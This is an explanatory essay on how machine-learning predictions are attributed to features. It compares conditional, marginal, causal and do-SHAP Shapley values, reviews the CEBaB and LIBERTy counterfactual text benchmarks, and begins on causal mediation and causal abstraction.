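SHAP takes its formula from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide a team's winnings. Let v(S) be what a subset S of the players would win without the others. The players join one at a time in random order, and each takes the amount by which their arrival raises the winnings. A player's *Shapley value* is the average of that amount over all possible orders. For n players, this is

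φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S that excludes player j. Two players can join in only two orders, so

φ_1 = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})].

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2021) lists the properties that make this division attractive. The shares add up to the total. Players who always contribute equally get equal shares, and a player who never changes the winnings gets nothing. If two games are combined by adding their winnings, each player's share of the combined game is the sum of their shares of the two games. No other rule has all of these properties.

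In SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, the features are the players and the prediction is the prize. The value v(∅) is the average prediction when no features are known, and v is the actual prediction when all of them are, so the shares add up to the difference between the two. For the subsets in between, someone has to choose a *value function*, a definition of v(S). In the three main candidates, f is the model, x_S is the known features' values in the case at hand, and R is the remaining features.

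- *Conditional*: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. This is the average prediction among cases that share the known values.
- *Marginal*: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. The researcher types the known values into the model and draws the rest from the data at random, whatever the known values are.
- *Causal*: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], where the do-operator acts on the features in the world, and the remaining features respond as the world's causal graph dictates.

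Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and also write it with the do-operator, as *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) still does. In this usage, the operator acts on the model's inputs, not on the world. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field and ask authors to report which value function they used, since the conditional and marginal versions generally agree only when the features are independent.

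### One prediction, divided three ways

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate the difference with a model that ignores one of its two inputs, f(x1, x2) = x1. The features X1 and X2 always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the prediction is 1. The average prediction is 0.5, so there is a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

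Every value function gives v(∅) = 0.5, v({1}) = 1 and v({1,2}) = 1. They can differ only on v({2}), the expected prediction when only X2 is known to be 1. Conditioning gives 1, because X1 is always 1 when X2 is. The marginal version gives 0.5, because it draws X1 independently of X2. In the causal version, setting X2 changes X1 only if X2 causes X1.

| Value function | v({2}) | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
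|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, if X1 causes X2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, if X2 causes X1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal, if a third variable causes both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For example, the conditional credit to X2 is ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25. All five rows use the same model and data.

### The model's input and the real-world feature

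Janzing and colleagues argue that only the marginal version explains the model. They distinguish the feature of a person or object from the number that someone feeds into the algorithm. In a loan application, these are the applicant's income and the entry in the income field. The entry normally copies the income, so the causal model contains the equation "entry = income". Intervening on the input replaces that equation with a constant and does not change the applicant's actual income.

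Nothing else about the applicant changes either. The other entries keep copying the applicant's other features, so they keep their usual joint distribution, including any correlations among themselves. For inputs, therefore,

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)],

which is the marginal value function. The derivation requires no view on whether education causes income or age causes both. The only causal fact it uses is that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program that computes one from the other.

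By this standard, the conditional version is wrong to give X2 a credit of 0.25 in the coin example, because the code never uses X2. Shapley's rule that players who contribute nothing get no credit doesn't prevent this, because the rule applies to v, and under conditioning v({2}) differs from v(∅).

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, but found it hard to compute and approximated it by treating the features as independent, which gives the marginal version. Janzing and colleagues think this approximation is the right quantity, and they wrote partly to stop others from "improving" it, as Aas and colleagues had tried to do in a paper that first appeared in 2019. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes the marginal version as the most common choice in practice. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional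 Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used SHAP implementation for decision trees, use it by default.

### Combinations that never occur

Aas and colleagues object that marginal sampling tests the model on cases that do not exist. They trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, including the lowest and highest balance over a year. Fixing a customer's highest balance and drawing the lowest at random from other customers can produce someone whose lowest balance exceeds their highest. A model's predictions far from its training data can be arbitrary, and marginal Shapley values include them in the average. The choice between marginal and conditional methods affected the explanations customers would have received. For one customer, the variability of the credit-account balance raised the prediction under one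 method and lowered it under the other.

As a remedy, Aas and colleagues propose drawing the missing features from an estimate of their distribution given the known ones. In a simulation with ten correlated features, this reduced the average error in the Shapley values from 1.182 to 0.199. But they measured the error against the conditional Shapley values, so a marginal method was bound to do badly. Janzing and colleagues ran the reverse comparison on linear models, taking each feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean as the truth, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value for such models. Both groups assumed the answer to the question in dispute, so their experiments can't settle it.

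Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, reject both versions. Their example against the marginal version is a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. If you fix the first two and draw the third at random, it will almost never equal their product. They also cite work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate illegally on realistic inputs but behave differently on the odd ones that SHAP generates, so the explanations make the models look fair. Changes inside a network also raise the question of how far a model's behaviour under unnatural conditions reveals its normal behaviour.

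Kumar and colleagues criticize the conditional version by showing that adding a redundant feature changes the explanation of what is effectively the same model. Adding a third record of the same coin lowers the conditional credit to X1 from 0.25 to 0.17 and gives the two records that the model ignores a combined 0.33. If one of the records were a protected characteristic and another a perfect proxy for it, two fairness audits of the same model could report different numbers just because they listed different features. Conditional values are also hard to compute, because 28 features have about 268 million subsets, each with its own conditional distribution to estimate.

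Some of their objections apply to Shapley values under any value function. For example, if f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)² and x follows a standard normal distribution, the average prediction is 0, so someone with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2 and a Shapley value of 2. Raising x to 2 would lower the prediction to 1, although the large positive Shapley value might suggest that a higher x would raise it. In another example, the model multiplies two independent features with mean zero. If their values are 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.5.

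A Shapley value of zero is equally hard to interpret. *Null importance* (2026) notes that its meaning depends on the value function, and that contributions to different subsets can cancel. For example, let f = x1(3 − 4·x2), where x1 and x2 are independent fair coins that both came up 1. Learning x1 before x2 raises the expected prediction by 0.5, and learning it after x2 lowers the expected prediction by 0.5, so the Shapley value of x1 is zero. But changing x1 to 0 would move the output from −1 to 0.

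The marginal version still describes interventions on the model in these cases, because every v(S) is the average result of such interventions. But the Shapley value averages many differences between these results, so someone who wants to know the effect of one particular change should make that change and run the model.

### Attributions for different purposes

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither the conditional nor the marginal version is right in general. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, and so should get marginal values. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success uses the model only to study patients, and so should get conditional values.

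Chen and colleagues tested the loan case with a logistic regression trained on data from the lender LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal or conditional Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result is not very surprising, because the model is linear in the log odds of default, the scale that the experiment used. Each marginal value therefore equals the effect of moving that feature to its average, as with Xie and Al-Moubayed's linear probe.

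For the biological case, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditioning credits genes that the Lasso dropped. But it also credits any gene that varies with an active one, so the ranking is a reasonable list of genes to test in the laboratory but doesn't estimate what altering a gene would do.

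Conditional credit for unused features can be useful. Using a health survey of 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit when they included it among the features to explain, because it is correlated with the inputs. If the excluded feature were race, its credit would be a warning that the inputs might be acting as proxies for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also detect such proxies.

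People outside the company sometimes cannot run the model, so they can only condition on a feature, not set it. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions from only a table of inputs and predictions, and describes the result as necessarily true to the data. In the two-coin example, such a table could not distinguish f = x1 from f = x2.

### Causal Shapley values

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes and colleagues (2020) accept that explanations should use the do-operator but reject the separation of a model's inputs from the real features they represent. Marginal Shapley values measure only *direct* effects on the prediction. If a gene influences a dozen measurements that a medical model uses, marginal values give the gene no credit unless it is also an input. Heskes and colleagues argue that people usually count such root causes when they explain an event.

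Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season, although the season affects the temperature. An autumn day and a winter day both reach 13°C. The marginal values are the same for both predictions, although 13°C is cool for that autumn and warm for winter. Suppose, for illustration, that the model predicts 100 rentals per degree, and that temperatures average 10°C over the year, 14°C in autumn and 5°C in winter. The model then predicts 1,300 rentals on both days, 300 above its average for the year.

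| Day | Version | Credit to season | Credit to temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn or winter | Marginal | 0 | +300 |
| Autumn | Causal | +200 | +100 |
| Winter | Causal | −250 | +550 |

In the winter row, setting the season to winter lowers the expected prediction from 1,000 to 500. The season adds nothing once the temperature is known, so averaging over the two orders halves that loss to give the season a value of −250. This is entirely an *indirect* effect, because the season affects the prediction only through temperature. Conditional values would be the same here, but if temperature caused season instead, or a third variable caused both, they would still give the season credit, while causal values would give it none.

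*Asymmetric* Shapley values, an alternative, keep only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the winter case, they give the season −500 and the temperature +800. Heskes and colleagues think either division may suit a given context, but they note that asymmetric values can change when an arrow with no causal effect is added. Consider a network that outputs 1 when two independent binary inputs differ. When the output is 1, each input gets a credit of 0.25. If someone adds an arrow from the first input to the second, with a causal effect of zero, the credits change to 0 and 0.5.

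All of these values depend on a causal graph that someone has to supply. *Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the graph from data and weights each feature's attribution by the strength of its causal paths. But in the coin example, three different graphs fit the data perfectly and do not all give the same credits, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge or an experiment. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) uses the graph in more detail, intervening on individual arrows because setting a whole feature does not isolate its effect along a single arrow.

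### The prediction and the outcome

Causal Shapley values use the world's causal graph, but they still explain a prediction because they average the model's output, f(X). If a model relies on symptoms, a feature can affect the prediction without affecting the thing predicted.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) contains a small example that shows this, although the paper uses it to compare conditional and causal values. X causes M, and M causes Y. For instance, X could be exposure to a virus, M the severity of the infection and Y the fever. Each has an average of 0.5. A model estimates M from its cause and its effect as 0.5X + 0.5Y, so the estimate for a patient with X = Y = 1 is 1. The same equations also determine the marginal values and the values for a fourth value function, v(S) = E[M | do(X_S = x_S)], which uses M itself instead of the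 model's output. This is *do-SHAP*, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022.

| Version | Exposure | Fever | What its value function measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.306 | 0.194 | The prediction to expect after learning some features |
| Marginal | 0.25 | 0.25 | The average prediction after overwriting some of the model's inputs |
| Causal | 0.375 | 0.125 | The average prediction after changing some features in the world |
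| do-SHAP | 0.5 | 0 | The average outcome after changing some features in the world |

A drug that lowered the patient's fever from 1 to 0 would lower the model's estimate from 1 to 0.5 but would not change the infection. The marginal and causal versions correctly give the fever some credit, because the model's estimate depends on it. But however faithful the explanation is, a doctor could still mistake that credit for a reason to treat the fever.

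Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) overlook this distinction in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* when they treat "causal Shapley value" as another name for the do-SHAP value, although Heskes and colleagues defined the causal Shapley value on the model's prediction. The two values are guaranteed to agree if the model's output for any set of inputs equals the average outcome that would follow from setting all those features in the world, and if no unmeasured variable affects both a feature and the outcome. Training a model to predict well ensures neither condition, and the fever model fails the first. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Their warning is true of effects in the world but too strong for effects on the model's output, which can be measured just by running the code.

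Do-SHAP needs demanding assumptions, which Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) explain in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* using a causal graph of salaries, in which age affects education and education affects seniority. Giving someone a degree may make them more senior, which the marginal version ignores. A degree cannot change their age, but the conditional version shifts the age distribution anyway, because people with degrees differ in age from people without them. One can find the effect of a degree on salary by comparing people of the same age with and without degrees, then averaging the results over everyone's ages. This works only if the graph is right and omits no unmeasured cause of both education and salary.

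Earlier methods needed a separate formula for every subset of features, and models to estimate each formula's terms. Ten features have 1,024 subsets. Parafita and colleagues instead train one structural causal model on the known graph and use it to simulate all the interventions. Witter and colleagues reduce the work further by noticing that many interventions are redundant. If X3 lies on every path from X1 to the outcome, setting both features has the same effect on the outcome as setting X3 alone. They also prove that if the data and the graph determine the effect of setting each feature alone, the data and the graph also determine the effect of setting any combination of features.

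Parafita and colleagues also assume that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. Impossible combinations are therefore a bigger problem for do-SHAP than for marginal values. In the coin example, nobody has observed X1 = 1 with X2 = 0. A programmer can still enter those values and see what the model does, but the data contain no information about what the outcome would be.

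## Changing a concept in the process that writes the text

Unlike a table of loan applications, a restaurant review doesn't come with its features already defined. A model reads the review as a string of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), but an owner who asks why the model gave it two stars wants to hear about the food or the service. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* (Bjøru et al., 2026) argues that explanations of models should use higher-level concepts because people explain things to one another that way, even though models handle pixels and tokens well enough.

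On this view, an intervention should change the concept that led someone to write the text, rather than a token or an activation. If the service had been good, for example, a diner would have written a different review, and the effect of service is the difference between the model's outputs on the two reviews. This effect is hard to measure because nobody wrote the second review. As with causal Shapley values, the do-operator acts on the world, while the outcome is still the model's prediction.

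### Average and individual concept effects

Let C be a concept that changes from c to c′, X the text, and f the model. The *average concept effect*, which Yash Goyal and colleagues introduced in 2019, is

E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)].

This is the average difference over everyone who might write a review. For one actual review x, written in circumstances u, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define the *individual concept effect* as

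E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x).

The second formula keeps everything else about the evening as it was. It still contains an expectation because a diner could describe the same evening in more than one way. If the model outputs a probability for each class, the effect is a list of the changes in those probabilities. For example, if the output goes from 70% negative and 30% positive to 40% negative and 60% positive, the effect is (−0.3, +0.3).

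The average effect can differ a great deal from the individual effects. If background noise raised the predicted rating by one star for half of the reviewers and lowered it by one star for the rest, the average effect would be zero, even though each individual effect was one star. Abraham and colleagues test explanations against individual effects because they think the most practical question is why a model gave its output for an actual input. They also define an absolute effect, which averages the size of the average effect over all pairs of values that the concept can take. Bjøru and colleagues instead use the *probability of sufficiency*, which is roughly the chance that changing the concept would be enough to change the model's output.

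### Recover, change, regenerate

Pearl's procedure calculates a counterfactual in three steps. It recovers the background noise from what actually happened, changes the variable of interest, and then recomputes everything that depends on that variable, with the noise held fixed. In the two-lamp example, the recovered noise was the result of the coin toss.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, publish a set of equations that show how this works for text. Their model invents nurses, who then describe themselves in interviews. One of them, James, is a 43-year-old African American man in a psychiatric department. The equation for a nurse's department is

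department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise),

limited to values from 0 to 3. Here 1 stands for intensive care and 2 for psychiatry, men have gender 1 and women 0, and African American nurses have race 0. For James, 0.9 plus the noise rounded to 2, so the noise was between 0.6 and 1.6. Suppose it was 0.8. After do(gender = 0), the sum is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which rounds to 1. If James had been a woman, she would have worked in intensive care, and that is where the published counterfactual puts her.

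Another equation determines whether the nurse experiences no violence at work (0), verbal violence (1) or physical violence (2):

violence = round(0.5 × (gender + department) − 0.2 × (age + race + license + tenure + seniority) + 0.8 + noise).

The five codes in the second bracket add up to 3 for James, and changing his gender doesn't affect them. If the noise is 0.4, he scores 1.5 − 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.1, which rounds to 2, physical violence. The woman in intensive care scores 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.1, which rounds to 1, verbal violence. If she had stayed in psychiatry, she would have scored 1.6, which also rounds to 2, so in this case gender changes the category only through the department. Someone who only replaced "male" with "female" in the interview would leave the nurse in psychiatry and miss this effect.

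The third step ends by regenerating the text, which requires an equation for how people write. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* that exact counterfactuals require the complete process that generated the data, which nobody has for real text. Researchers therefore either approximate the counterfactual text or invent a process that generates text.

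### CEBaB: counterfactuals written by people

Abraham and colleagues approximated this kind of change by paying people to rewrite 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable with one concept changed (food, service, ambiance or noise). Each concept could be positive, negative or unmentioned. One of their toy examples reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", and making the waiter friendly raises the rating from four stars to five. The collection grew to 15,089 texts. Five people labeled the concepts in each text and five rated it overall. According to the majority of labelers, 99% of the edits achieved the intended change.

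Pairs of texts that differ in one concept show how much that concept changes the human ratings and a model's ratings. The model is BERT, an early language model that the researchers trained to predict the star ratings. The numbers are average changes in stars when a concept goes from negative to positive.

| Concept | Human ratings | BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
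| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT reacts to service much more strongly than people do. A faithful explanation of BERT should therefore report an effect of 1.42, even though 0.98 is closer to the effect of service on diners.

Abraham and colleagues then asked six existing explanation methods to predict the individual effects, and compared them with a simple baseline. The baseline finds a different review that already has the desired combination of concepts, runs the model on both reviews, and subtracts one output from the other. To estimate how a polite waiter would have changed the model's output for the lobster review, it might use a review that praises another restaurant's pizza, atmosphere and service. The researchers measured errors in direction, in size, and in both together. The baseline was the best method overall, and only two others equaled it on any measure.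 These were INLP, which removes the linear traces of a concept from the model's internal representation, and S-Learner, which fits a regression from concept labels to the model's outputs.

The comparison was not entirely fair. The baseline and S-Learner had access to the direction of the concept change and to predicted labels for all four concepts, while several of the methods that did worse had neither. Even so, a method meant to explain a model should outperform a baseline that uses another person's review.

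Human rewrites can also change more than the intended concept. In one published pair of rewrites of the same review, the text meant to make the ambiance negative reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and got one star. The text meant to leave ambiance out reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and got five. Three of the five labelers said they couldn't tell from the second text what the ambiance was like, so the pair counts as a change in ambiance alone, even though the opinion of the whole visit is also reversed. The instruction let the writer choose how to remove the concept.

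### Order-faithfulness

Many explanation methods give each concept an importance score on an arbitrary scale, so comparing these scores directly with changes in probability makes little sense. Gat and colleagues propose a weaker requirement. A method is *order-faithful* if it scores one change of concept above another exactly when the first has the greater average causal effect on the model:

S(C₁) > S(C₂) if and only if effect(C₁) > effect(C₂),

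where S is the method's expected score. They argue that this is necessary for faithfulness. If an explanation of a hiring model ranks experience above gender, and gender in fact has the larger effect, the explanation has misdescribed how the model decides, whatever scale it uses. The requirement is not sufficient, since a method can get every ranking right and every size wrong. Applied strictly, it is also harsh on near-ties. If two effects are 0.50 and 0.49, estimates that are off by only 0.01 can reverse them, which is a good reason to count the share of correct rankings instead of demanding all of them.

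Toker and colleagues turn the idea into a score for individual texts. For every pair of concept changes, they check whether the explanation scores and the reference effects rank the two changes in the same order, then average the results over pairs, classes and texts. They also report *error distance*, the average gap between predicted and actual effects.

The two measures can rank methods differently. Suppose removing an applicant's degree lowers a model's probability of recommending them by 0.6, and removing their volunteering lowers it by 0.2.

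| | Degree | Volunteering | Average error | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference effect | −0.6 | −0.2 | | |
| Method A | −0.15 | −0.05 | (0.45 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.30 | correct |
| Method B | −0.45 | −0.5 | (0.15 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.225 | reversed |

Method B has the smaller error but would tell the applicant that volunteering matters more than the degree. Method A gives exactly a quarter of each true effect, so its ranking is right and its sizes are useless without rescaling. An applicant deciding what to work on needs the order, while a regulator asking whether an effect exceeds some limit needs the size. (The actual error distance is a little more complicated. It averages three measures of the gap between the lists of changes, one of which considers only direction and one only size.)

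Gat and colleagues also prove a theorem about order-faithfulness. In one half, they take any method that uses only observed data and add a hidden common cause to the process behind the data. They choose it so that the data look the same but the order of two effects on some model is reversed. The method gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. In the other half, they prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. But the proof assumes that the approximate counterfactuals give the same expected prediction as the real intervention, which is uncertain in practice.

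Gat and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite each CEBaB review with one concept changed and the *confounders* (concepts that influence both the changed concept and the text) held fixed. The rewrites seemed to come close to changing the concept in the process that writes the text. Averaged over five models, their error was 0.32, or 0.30 when the prompt included examples. The error was 0.52 for the best method for matching each review to an existing one, and 0.66 for random matching.

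### LIBERTy: counterfactuals from a stipulated process

LIBERTy uses an entirely invented process, so researchers can carry out all three steps exactly. Toker and colleagues first draw a causal graph of the concepts and write an equation for each concept, like the equations for James's department. The equations contain random noise, and the program records its value for every invented person, so researchers can complete the first step of the counterfactual procedure by looking up that value.

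The last equation is a language model, GPT-4o, which receives the concept values and writes the text. It runs at temperature zero, so it always picks the most probable next token. With random sampling, the counterfactual text could tell a completely different story from the original because of random choices that nobody had recorded. But at temperature zero the model writes only one text for each combination of concept values, and these texts all sound alike. To add some variety, Toker and colleagues include two more sources of noise, which another model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, helped to write. A *persona* supplies personal details, such as being a nurse who took up Spanish after turning 40, and a *template* supplies a structure, often abstracted from a real document. The counterfactual text uses the same persona and template as the original.

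There are three datasets, each with texts of roughly 300 to 350 words:

- In *workplace violence*, a model reads an interview with a nurse and predicts whether the nurse will experience violence. The graph is adapted from a study of nurses in Minnesota.
- In *disease detection*, a model reads a medical forum post and chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. Here the disease causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom has no effect on the disease, though it may affect the prediction.
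- In *CV screening*, a model grades a job applicant's personal statement. Gender affects the applicant's quality only through other concepts, such as education.

The datasets contain 3,247 pairs of texts for testing. Toker and colleagues explain five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) on 1,500 texts per dataset, and used Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) and GPT-4o without training on the task.

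### Which methods predict the effects

Toker and colleagues compare eight explanation methods. Five of them look for existing texts that have the desired value of the concept and otherwise resemble the original, and average over the three best matches. The table gives averages over models and datasets. The last column gives the share of concept pairs that a method ranks correctly by importance for a whole dataset.

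| Method | Error distance | Order, single texts | Order, whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match by a DeBERTa trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Match by predicted probabilities of the concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Match by predicted concept labels (the CEBaB baseline) | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Match by a general sentence-similarity model | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Match by a DeBERTa not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
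| Rewrite the text with Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Erase the concept from the activations (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ConceptSHAP | – | – | 0.41 |

The last two rows cover only the three models that Toker and colleagues trained. The LEACE results cover only the disease data, because erasing a concept makes sense for a symptom but not for a person's age.

The best method has an advantage partly because the network it uses resembles some of the models it explains. It compares texts using a DeBERTa network trained to make the same prediction as the explained models. When the explained model is also a trained DeBERTa, the method's error is 0.16, less than half that of the runner-up. When the explained model is GPT-4o, the method's error is 0.48, against 0.52 for the runner-up. Even the best method can mislead an auditor. For GPT-4o on CVs, the three concepts with the largest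 effects were work experience, education and race, but the method listed education, work experience and age.

Rewriting with a language model was clearly the best method on CEBaB, but on LIBERTy it did worse than all five matching methods. Toker and colleagues believe that CEBaB favored it. People and language models both make a small edit to the existing text, so agreement between them shows that the model edits like a person, but not necessarily that either has found the effect of the concept. This seems right, but LIBERTy also favors methods whose texts come from a source like its own. Its reference texts and the texts available for matching are both written by GPT-4o following the equations, whereas Gemini, which does the rewriting, was never given any data from this process.

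The choice of prompt probably did not decide the result. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CVs and used the one that names both the confounders and the *mediators* (concepts that the changed concept influences). They said it performed best, but it ranked third in their averages, with an error of 0.57 against 0.54 for the best prompt. Even the best prompt would have done worse than all five matching methods. The results also show how much Gat and colleagues' theorem depends on its premise, since only 61% of concept pairs were in the right order when a capable language model wrote the counterfactuals.

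### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

Toker and colleagues also use the same pairs of texts to examine the models themselves. For each change of concept, they add up the absolute changes in the model's class probabilities and average the totals over texts. They then compare this average with the change's effect on the true label, calculated from the equations.

| Dataset | Concept | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 | Effect in the equations |
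|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Race | 0.724 | 0.224 | 0.484 |
| | Gender | 0.594 | 0.227 | 1.271 |
| | Age | 0.300 | 0.226 | 1.154 |
| | Department | 1.203 | 0.227 | 1.232 |
| | Tenure | 0.256 | 0.211 | 0.613 |
| CVs | Race | 0.417 | 0.374 | 0.636 |
| | Gender | 0.208 | 0.283 | 0.369 |
| | Age | 0.355 | 0.397 | 0.913 |
| | Work experience | 0.727 | 0.381 | 0.866 |
| | Certificates | 0.227 | 0.329 | 0.599 |

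Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary language models are markedly less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to be. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-4o is the only proprietary model in the test, and its reaction to race in the violence data is larger than the equations imply. Llama-3.1 hardly reacts to any concept in that dataset, demographic or not. GPT-4o also underreacts to tenure and certificates, which no developer has a reason to suppress. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that neither model was trained on these datasets, so neither could have learned relationships that the researchers had made up.

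The scores also can't show whether a model responds to race or gender directly, because they measure total effects. In the violence data, changing a nurse's race or gender can change the nurse's department, the concept GPT-4o reacts to most. In the CV data, changing an applicant's race can change their education. An auditor looking for discrimination would usually also want to hold department or education fixed. Both models date from 2024, and their successors may behave differently.

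### Gold, silver and the text-writing model

Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver" because the process and the texts are synthetic, though they consider them exact, or "gold", with respect to the process they defined. One objection is that this process is made up. For example, the equation for a nurse's department codes four racial groups from 0 to 3 and multiplies the code by 0.4, which is clearly not a realistic account of nursing careers.

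LIBERTy replies that this doesn't matter, because faithfulness concerns the explained model and not the world. A model trained on invented data, or one that relies on a spurious correlation, still responds to each text in a particular way, and an explanation should predict those responses. This is a good defense of using LIBERTy to compare explanation methods, but a weaker defense of the effects themselves, because the graph determines which other concepts change along with the chosen one. Without the arrow from gender to department, the counterfactual James would stay in psychiatry, the model would read a different interview, and the reference effect of gender might change even though the model had not. Bjøru and colleagues argue more generally that the choice of causal model limits what an explanation covers, so readers need to know which one was used.

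A more serious objection is that GPT-4o may change more than the concept when it regenerates a text. In one published pair, the only concept changed is a digital marketer's socioeconomic background, which goes from low to medium. But the second statement also adds that she has embraced "opportunities to lead teams" and has increased client engagement. If a screening model rates the second statement higher, it may be because of the leadership experience, but LIBERTy would record the difference as an effect of socioeconomic background. In the counterfactual version of James's interview, the nurse is no longer named, and there is a new sentence praising her colleagues.

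LIBERTy's definitions don't count this as an error. GPT-4o is the equation for the text, so anything it writes differently after the intervention is part of the concept's effect. Woodward's conditions also allow this, because the extra changes lie on the path from the concept to the prediction. But the effect then includes GPT-4o's own associations with social class, as well as chance differences in wording that changing one line of a prompt can cause. These chance differences should mostly cancel out when researchers average over hundreds of texts, so average effects are more reliable than individual ones, but LIBERTy uses individual effects for its main scores.

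To support their method, Toker and colleagues report a human evaluation in which thirteen annotators found 94.2% of the concept values in the texts. The annotators also gave the pairs an average of 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written both in a parallel world where only the listed concepts differed. The CVs scored lowest, at 84.7% and 4.07, which Toker and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's caution about sensitive topics. Changing a concept that never appears in the text can't affect the model in the intended way, so some of the reference effects for CVs are probably too small. Toker and colleagues also argue that synthetic inputs are becoming realistic because language models write a growing share of real text. That may be true of cover letters, but applicants who use a chatbot don't usually tell it to mention every item on a list that includes their race and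 social class.

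## Replacing the model's internal states

CEBaB and LIBERTy evaluate an explanation using the outputs a model gives for different texts. Two models that gave the same output for every text would have identical concept effects, even if they computed those outputs in different ways. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) criticises LIME on similar grounds. LIME is a popular method that approximates a model's behaviour near one input with a simpler model, and it gives the same explanation for any two models that behave alike. Its supporters consider this an advantage, but Geiger and colleagues argue that it leaves the explanation unconnected to what happens between the input and the output.

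People want a short algorithm, such as "first find the correct option, then look up its letter", and evidence that the network uses it. On this view, outputs alone can't provide that evidence, so researchers have to replace activations.

### Causal mediation analysis

An early way of doing this was causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Pearl defined this indirect effect in 2001, and Jesse Vig and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2020.

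Suppose a network has one input x, an activation z = x, and an output y = x + 3z. Changing x from 0 to 1 raises y from 0 to 4, so the *total* effect is 4. Running the network on x = 0 with z = 1 copied from the x = 1 run gives y = 3, so the *indirect* effect, which passes through z, is 3. Running it on x = 1 with z kept at 0 gives y = 1, so the *direct* effect is 1.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here, but they don't always. If y = x × z and z normally equals x, changing x from 0 to 1 raises y from 0 to 1. Copying z = 1 into the run on x = 0 leaves y at 0, while copying z = 0 into the run on x = 1 lowers y from 1 to 0. One researcher could conclude that z carries none of the effect and another that it carries all of it, so researchers should report which run received the copy.

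Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect a component carries, without any hypothesis about what the component represents. An entire layer often carries the whole effect because every path from the input to the output passes through it.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* adds a hypothesis about how the network computes its output. Researchers propose a high-level causal model, a small algorithm with named variables, and specify which activations correspond to each variable. A Stanford AI Lab blog post gives the example of a network that always adds three numbers a, b and c correctly. The hypothesis is that the network first stores S = a + b and then adds c.

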